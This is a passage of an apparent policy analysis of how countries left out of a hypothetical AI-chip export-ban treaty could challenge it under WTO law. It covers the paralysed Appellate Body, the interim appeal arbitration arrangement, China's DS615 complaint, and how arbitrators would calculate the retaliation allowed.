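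The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO Appellate Body for the 100th time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. It did so for the 102nd time on 24 November, when Colombia presented a proposal on behalf of 132 members to fill the seats. The United States says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

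A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, even though nobody is there to hear it. Members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is finished, so the winner gets no compliance deadline and no permission to retaliate. Lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) counted 25 disputes with appeals pending at the end of 2022.

When the United States appealed the rulings on its security measures, it said openly that it was not asking the WTO to reconsider US security decisions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *WTO Reform Should Include Clarification of National Security Exception, U.S. Says*). It has since appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits in the same way (RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*).

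Governments keep bringing WTO cases anyway. *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, reports a modest rise in new cases. A panel report that members have not adopted can still help in a negotiation. China and Türkiye have asked members to delay adopting the panel report in their electric-vehicle dispute until 17 December 2026 while they look for a settlement.

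In October 2026 WTO members discussed making panel reports final, which would let State A win at the panel stage. The General Council met the same month and made no decisions on reform, Law360 reported.

### The interim appeal arrangement

In 2020, some WTO members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its participants promise to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten, and to accept the result. Any WTO member may join. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023), written after the arbitrators had issued their first award, describes how the arrangement works.

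The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), a statement from March, lists 34 participants in the arbitration scheme. Nine are in Europe: the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Ukraine, Moldova and Montenegro. Eleven are in Asia and the Pacific: Japan, China, Hong Kong, Macao, Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Pakistan, Australia and New Zealand. Thirteen are in the Americas: Canada, Mexico, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Colombia, Ecuador, Uruguay, Paraguay, Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Guatemala and Barbados. Benin is the only African participant. Cambodia joined in September. If the EU's member states are counted separately, the participants now number 62 WTO members and account for 60.4 per cent of world trade (The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026)).

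The arrangement applies only if both sides belong to it. *Appeals After the Appellate Body* points out that if only one does, the loser can still appeal into the void. State A should therefore join before it brings a case.

| Supplier | Main role in AI chips | In the interim arrangement? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design and chip-making equipment | No |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of most AI chips | No |
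| South Korea | Memory chips used alongside AI processors | No |
| Japan | Chip-making equipment and materials | Yes |
| Netherlands | The most advanced lithography machines | Yes, with the EU |
| China | Its own AI chips, and minerals used in chip-making | Yes |
| Malaysia and Singapore | Chip assembly and testing | Yes |

The three most important suppliers of finished AI chips are all outside. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* names Japan and the Netherlands, along with the United States, as key producers of advanced chip-making equipment. State A could therefore get an enforceable ruling on much of the equipment ban, but probably not on the ban on chips, which are what most of its companies want.

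Buying from another country would not get around the American controls either. According to *United States Announces Export Controls*, all high-end chips have some connection to American technology, which lets the United States restrict chips that foreign factories make. Even if Taiwan were willing to sell to State A, the United States might forbid the sale.

This could also affect which countries agree to the treaty. Japan and the EU would risk authorised retaliation for applying a ban that the United States could apply without that risk. They would have more reason than the United States to insist on a clause that could withstand a WTO panel's review, or to ask for a waiver first.

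### China's complaint about American chip controls

The nearest real equivalent to State A's complaint is WTO case DS615, in which China requested consultations on the American chip controls on 12 December 2022.

China says the controls breach GATT Articles I and XI, and Article X, which requires governments to publish trade rules promptly and apply them reasonably. Jaffe explains that the publication claim is based on China's allegation that the United States told some chip companies to apply for licences before it had published the requirement. Under three other WTO agreements, China argues that the controls stop patent owners from selling or licensing their patents, impose unlawful conditions on investment, and restrict Americans' services to Chinese chip factories without a fair procedure.

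China did not claim a breach of Article XIII, although the controls treat destinations very differently. Its services claim is based on procedural fairness rather than the GATS most-favoured-nation rule, perhaps because its lawyers also doubted that the rule protects foreign customers.

The United States agreed to talk but repeated its usual position that the WTO cannot review security measures. It let Taiwan join the talks but refused Russia, citing the invasion of Ukraine and doubting that Russia had a substantial interest in the case.

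China could have requested a panel in February 2023. Instead it has amended its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025 after a new round of controls, and no panel exists. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending. In June 2026 China's commerce ministry was still protesting the controls at press briefings (Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026)).

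The likelihood of an appeal into the void cannot be the whole explanation. China filed its complaint about the American clean-energy tax credits in March 2024, according to USTR's *Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act*. The Appellate Body had by then been out of action for over four years, yet China pursued the case to a ruling. A ruling on chips is riskier for China. If it lost, other governments would feel freer to refuse it chips, and if it won, other countries could use the ruling against its own restrictions on mineral exports.

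DS615 also names only the United States, although China did ask the WTO to review the reported deal among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to limit China's access to chip-making equipment (Ip, *China seeks WTO review of chip export restrictions led by US*). A formal complaint against Japan or the Netherlands would now be more likely to end in a binding ruling, since both take part in the interim arrangement.

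South Korea took a similar case further, but it also ended without a ruling. In 2019 South Korea complained that Japan had tightened licensing for three products used to make chips. WTO members set up a panel in July 2020, but South Korea withdrew the complaint in March 2023. Economists cited by Jaffe found that Japan's controls had drastically cut trade between the two countries in the affected chemicals, while both traded more with the United States.

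### How much retaliation a lost chip supply would justify

Suppose State A sues Country X, a treaty party in the interim arrangement, and wins, but Country X keeps its ban. State A can ask for compensation, such as lower tariffs on its other exports, but Country X may refuse. State A can then ask the WTO for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on Country X's goods. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm the breach causes, and arbitrators settle any disagreement about the amount.

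Before the ban, Country X sold State A $3.0 billion of chips a year. It now sells $0.2 billion, all of it older chips that the treaty does not cover. The lost trade is worth $2.8 billion a year.

If State A had lost $2.8 billion of exports, the calculation would be fairly routine. Arbitrators usually estimate how much more the winner would be selling if the loser had complied, and let the winner block about that value of the loser's goods. The figure is only a convention, because an exporter that loses a sale also saves the cost of making the product. Spamann argues in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice* that it is a mistake to see such retaliation as restoring a balance between the two countries.

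The convention fits lost imports even less well, because State A still has the $2.8 billion it would have spent. It has lost only the benefit of the chips beyond their price. Suppose it replaces $1.0 billion of them with equivalent chips from a supplier outside the treaty, which charges $1.5 billion, an extra cost of $0.5 billion. It cannot replace the other $1.8 billion of chips. Its companies would have earned $2.4 billion from those, so they lose $0.6 billion. The total harm is $1.1 billion, well under half the value of the lost trade.

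Arbitrators also have to decide what would have happened without the breach. *The 'Equivalent' Standard in WTO Arbitrations of Trade Remedy Disputes* finds that this is difficult even in disputes about ordinary import duties. State A could say that demand for chips was growing quickly and that it would have been buying $5.0 billion a year by now. Country X could answer that it was never obliged to sell without conditions, and that if it had replaced the ban with a lawful licensing system, State A might have bought $1.2 billion of chips for inspected data centres.

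| Basis for the calculation | Sum | Retaliation allowed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trade, compared with sales before the ban | $3.0 billion − $0.2 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Net loss to State A's buyers | $0.5 billion + $0.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Lost trade, allowing for growth in demand | $5.0 billion − $0.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Lost trade, compared with lawful licensing | $1.2 billion − $0.2 billion | $1.0 billion |

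State A might also claim that the shortage had slowed its whole economy, but that claim would probably fail. In the banana dispute, arbitrators refused to count American fertiliser and machinery that Latin American growers would have bought if they had sold more bananas to Europe. Arbitrators in State A's case would probably start from the value of lost trade, which is easier to verify than lost profits. Country X's best argument for a low figure is therefore the comparison with lawful licensing.

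Even permission to retaliate on $2.8 billion of trade might not help State A much. If it buys $4 billion of other goods from Country X each year, using the full permission would mean blocking 70 per cent of them, and its people would lose cars and medicines as well as chips.

State A might do better by withholding something that Country X needs. Arbitrators check the value of the retaliation but not the choice of product, so State A could ask for permission to stop exporting a mineral that costs Country X only $50 million a year but that its chip factories cannot run without. If retaliation in goods would be ineffective, State A could ask for permission to stop protecting Country X's patents and copyrights, perhaps including those on chip designs. After the internet gambling dispute, Antigua and Barbuda won a right of this kind, worth up to $21 million a year.

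State A could retaliate only for Country X's share of the lost trade. If most of State A's chips had come from the United States or Taiwan, winning a case against Country X would let it retaliate for only a small part of its losses.

### Claiming a lost benefit without a breach

If Country X persuaded a panel that one of the exceptions justified its ban, State A could still bring a non-violation claim, as it could against a ban covered by a waiver. State A would have to show that the benefit it lost came from a promise Country X made in the WTO.

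Most such promises limit import tariffs, which protects State A's exports but not its supplies. State A would have to show a connection between its lost supplies and its exports. For example, Country X might have promised duty-free entry for computer servers. If State A's factories could no longer build servers without Country X's chips, that promise would be worthless to them.

State A would also have to prove that it could not have foreseen the ban. It could say that nobody was planning an AI treaty when Country X made its tariff promise in the 1990s. Country X would answer that governments were already restricting exports of advanced electronics during the Cold War. That is a strong reply, and even if State A overcame it, it could expect at most some other adjustment, such as a lower tariff.

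### Retaliation without the WTO's permission

A government that supplies something the parties need may restrict its exports to them instead of requesting a WTO panel. China's December 2024 ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, for example, raised the prices of those minerals.

A later exchange shows how quickly this can work. At the end of September 2025, the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by them. By 1 November it had agreed to suspend the extension for a year, and in return China agreed to ease some of its mineral controls. China's WTO complaint had been pending for almost three years and had produced nothing comparable. But the main US chip controls stayed in place.

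Few countries have China's hold over minerals, but others can raise tariffs without waiting for the WTO, as Canada did in March 2025 in response to new American tariffs. The United States then brought up Canada's tariffs in its reply to Canada's WTO complaint. If State A raised tariffs this way, it would risk a countersuit and find it harder to present itself as the side defending the rules.

Non-parties could also subsidize their own chip industries. Kim estimates that $53 billion in American subsidies for chip factories helped set off a $380 billion subsidy race among WTO members. New chip industries outside an AI treaty might be worse for its parties than a lawsuit, because their chips would weaken both the ban and the argument that it was necessary.

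### Why nobody has challenged the older bans

Some of the older treaties have few possible complainants. Only three WTO members, Israel, Egypt and Taiwan, are outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI treaty would probably start with far fewer members. If it began with 60 WTO members, the other 106 could bring a case, and that number would fall only as more countries joined.

The trade at stake was also small. Taiwan imported about $5 million of restricted chemicals from China over nearly three years, and the market for CFCs was disappearing. The trade in AI chips is worth far more, and demand for them has been growing. Many poorer countries buy too few chips to justify the legal fees of a case, but countries with large data centres would lose the most and can best afford to sue.

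Some non-parties could keep their trade without suing. Seven developing countries avoided the ozone treaty's ban on HCFC trade because of data they had already reported, and American waste companies could rely on separate agreements. Non-parties could keep trading in AI chips this way only if the negotiators wrote a workable exemption. The example clause has none, so without suing, State B could legally get its chips only by joining the treaty.

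The political risk of suing is harder to judge. A government that sued over CFCs or the ingredients of nerve gas would have had to defend them in public. State A could say that it wanted chips for its hospitals and universities, which is much less embarrassing. But it might still hold back because it depends on the parties for aid or military protection, or hopes to join the treaty later on good terms.

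Governments have also been reluctant to challenge one another's security restrictions, since many have their own to protect. Security-based export controls are common, but Jaffe counts very few complaints about them in nearly eighty years. This reluctance would probably extend to AI chips, at least among countries that make sensitive technology themselves. It would be weakest if the parties defended the ban on health grounds, because a complainant could then attack the ban without questioning any country's right to protect its security.

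State B is therefore the most likely to sue, because it has the strongest case and can defend its AI policy in public. It would do best to sue Japan or the EU, because the loser could not block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is no longer able to hear appeals.
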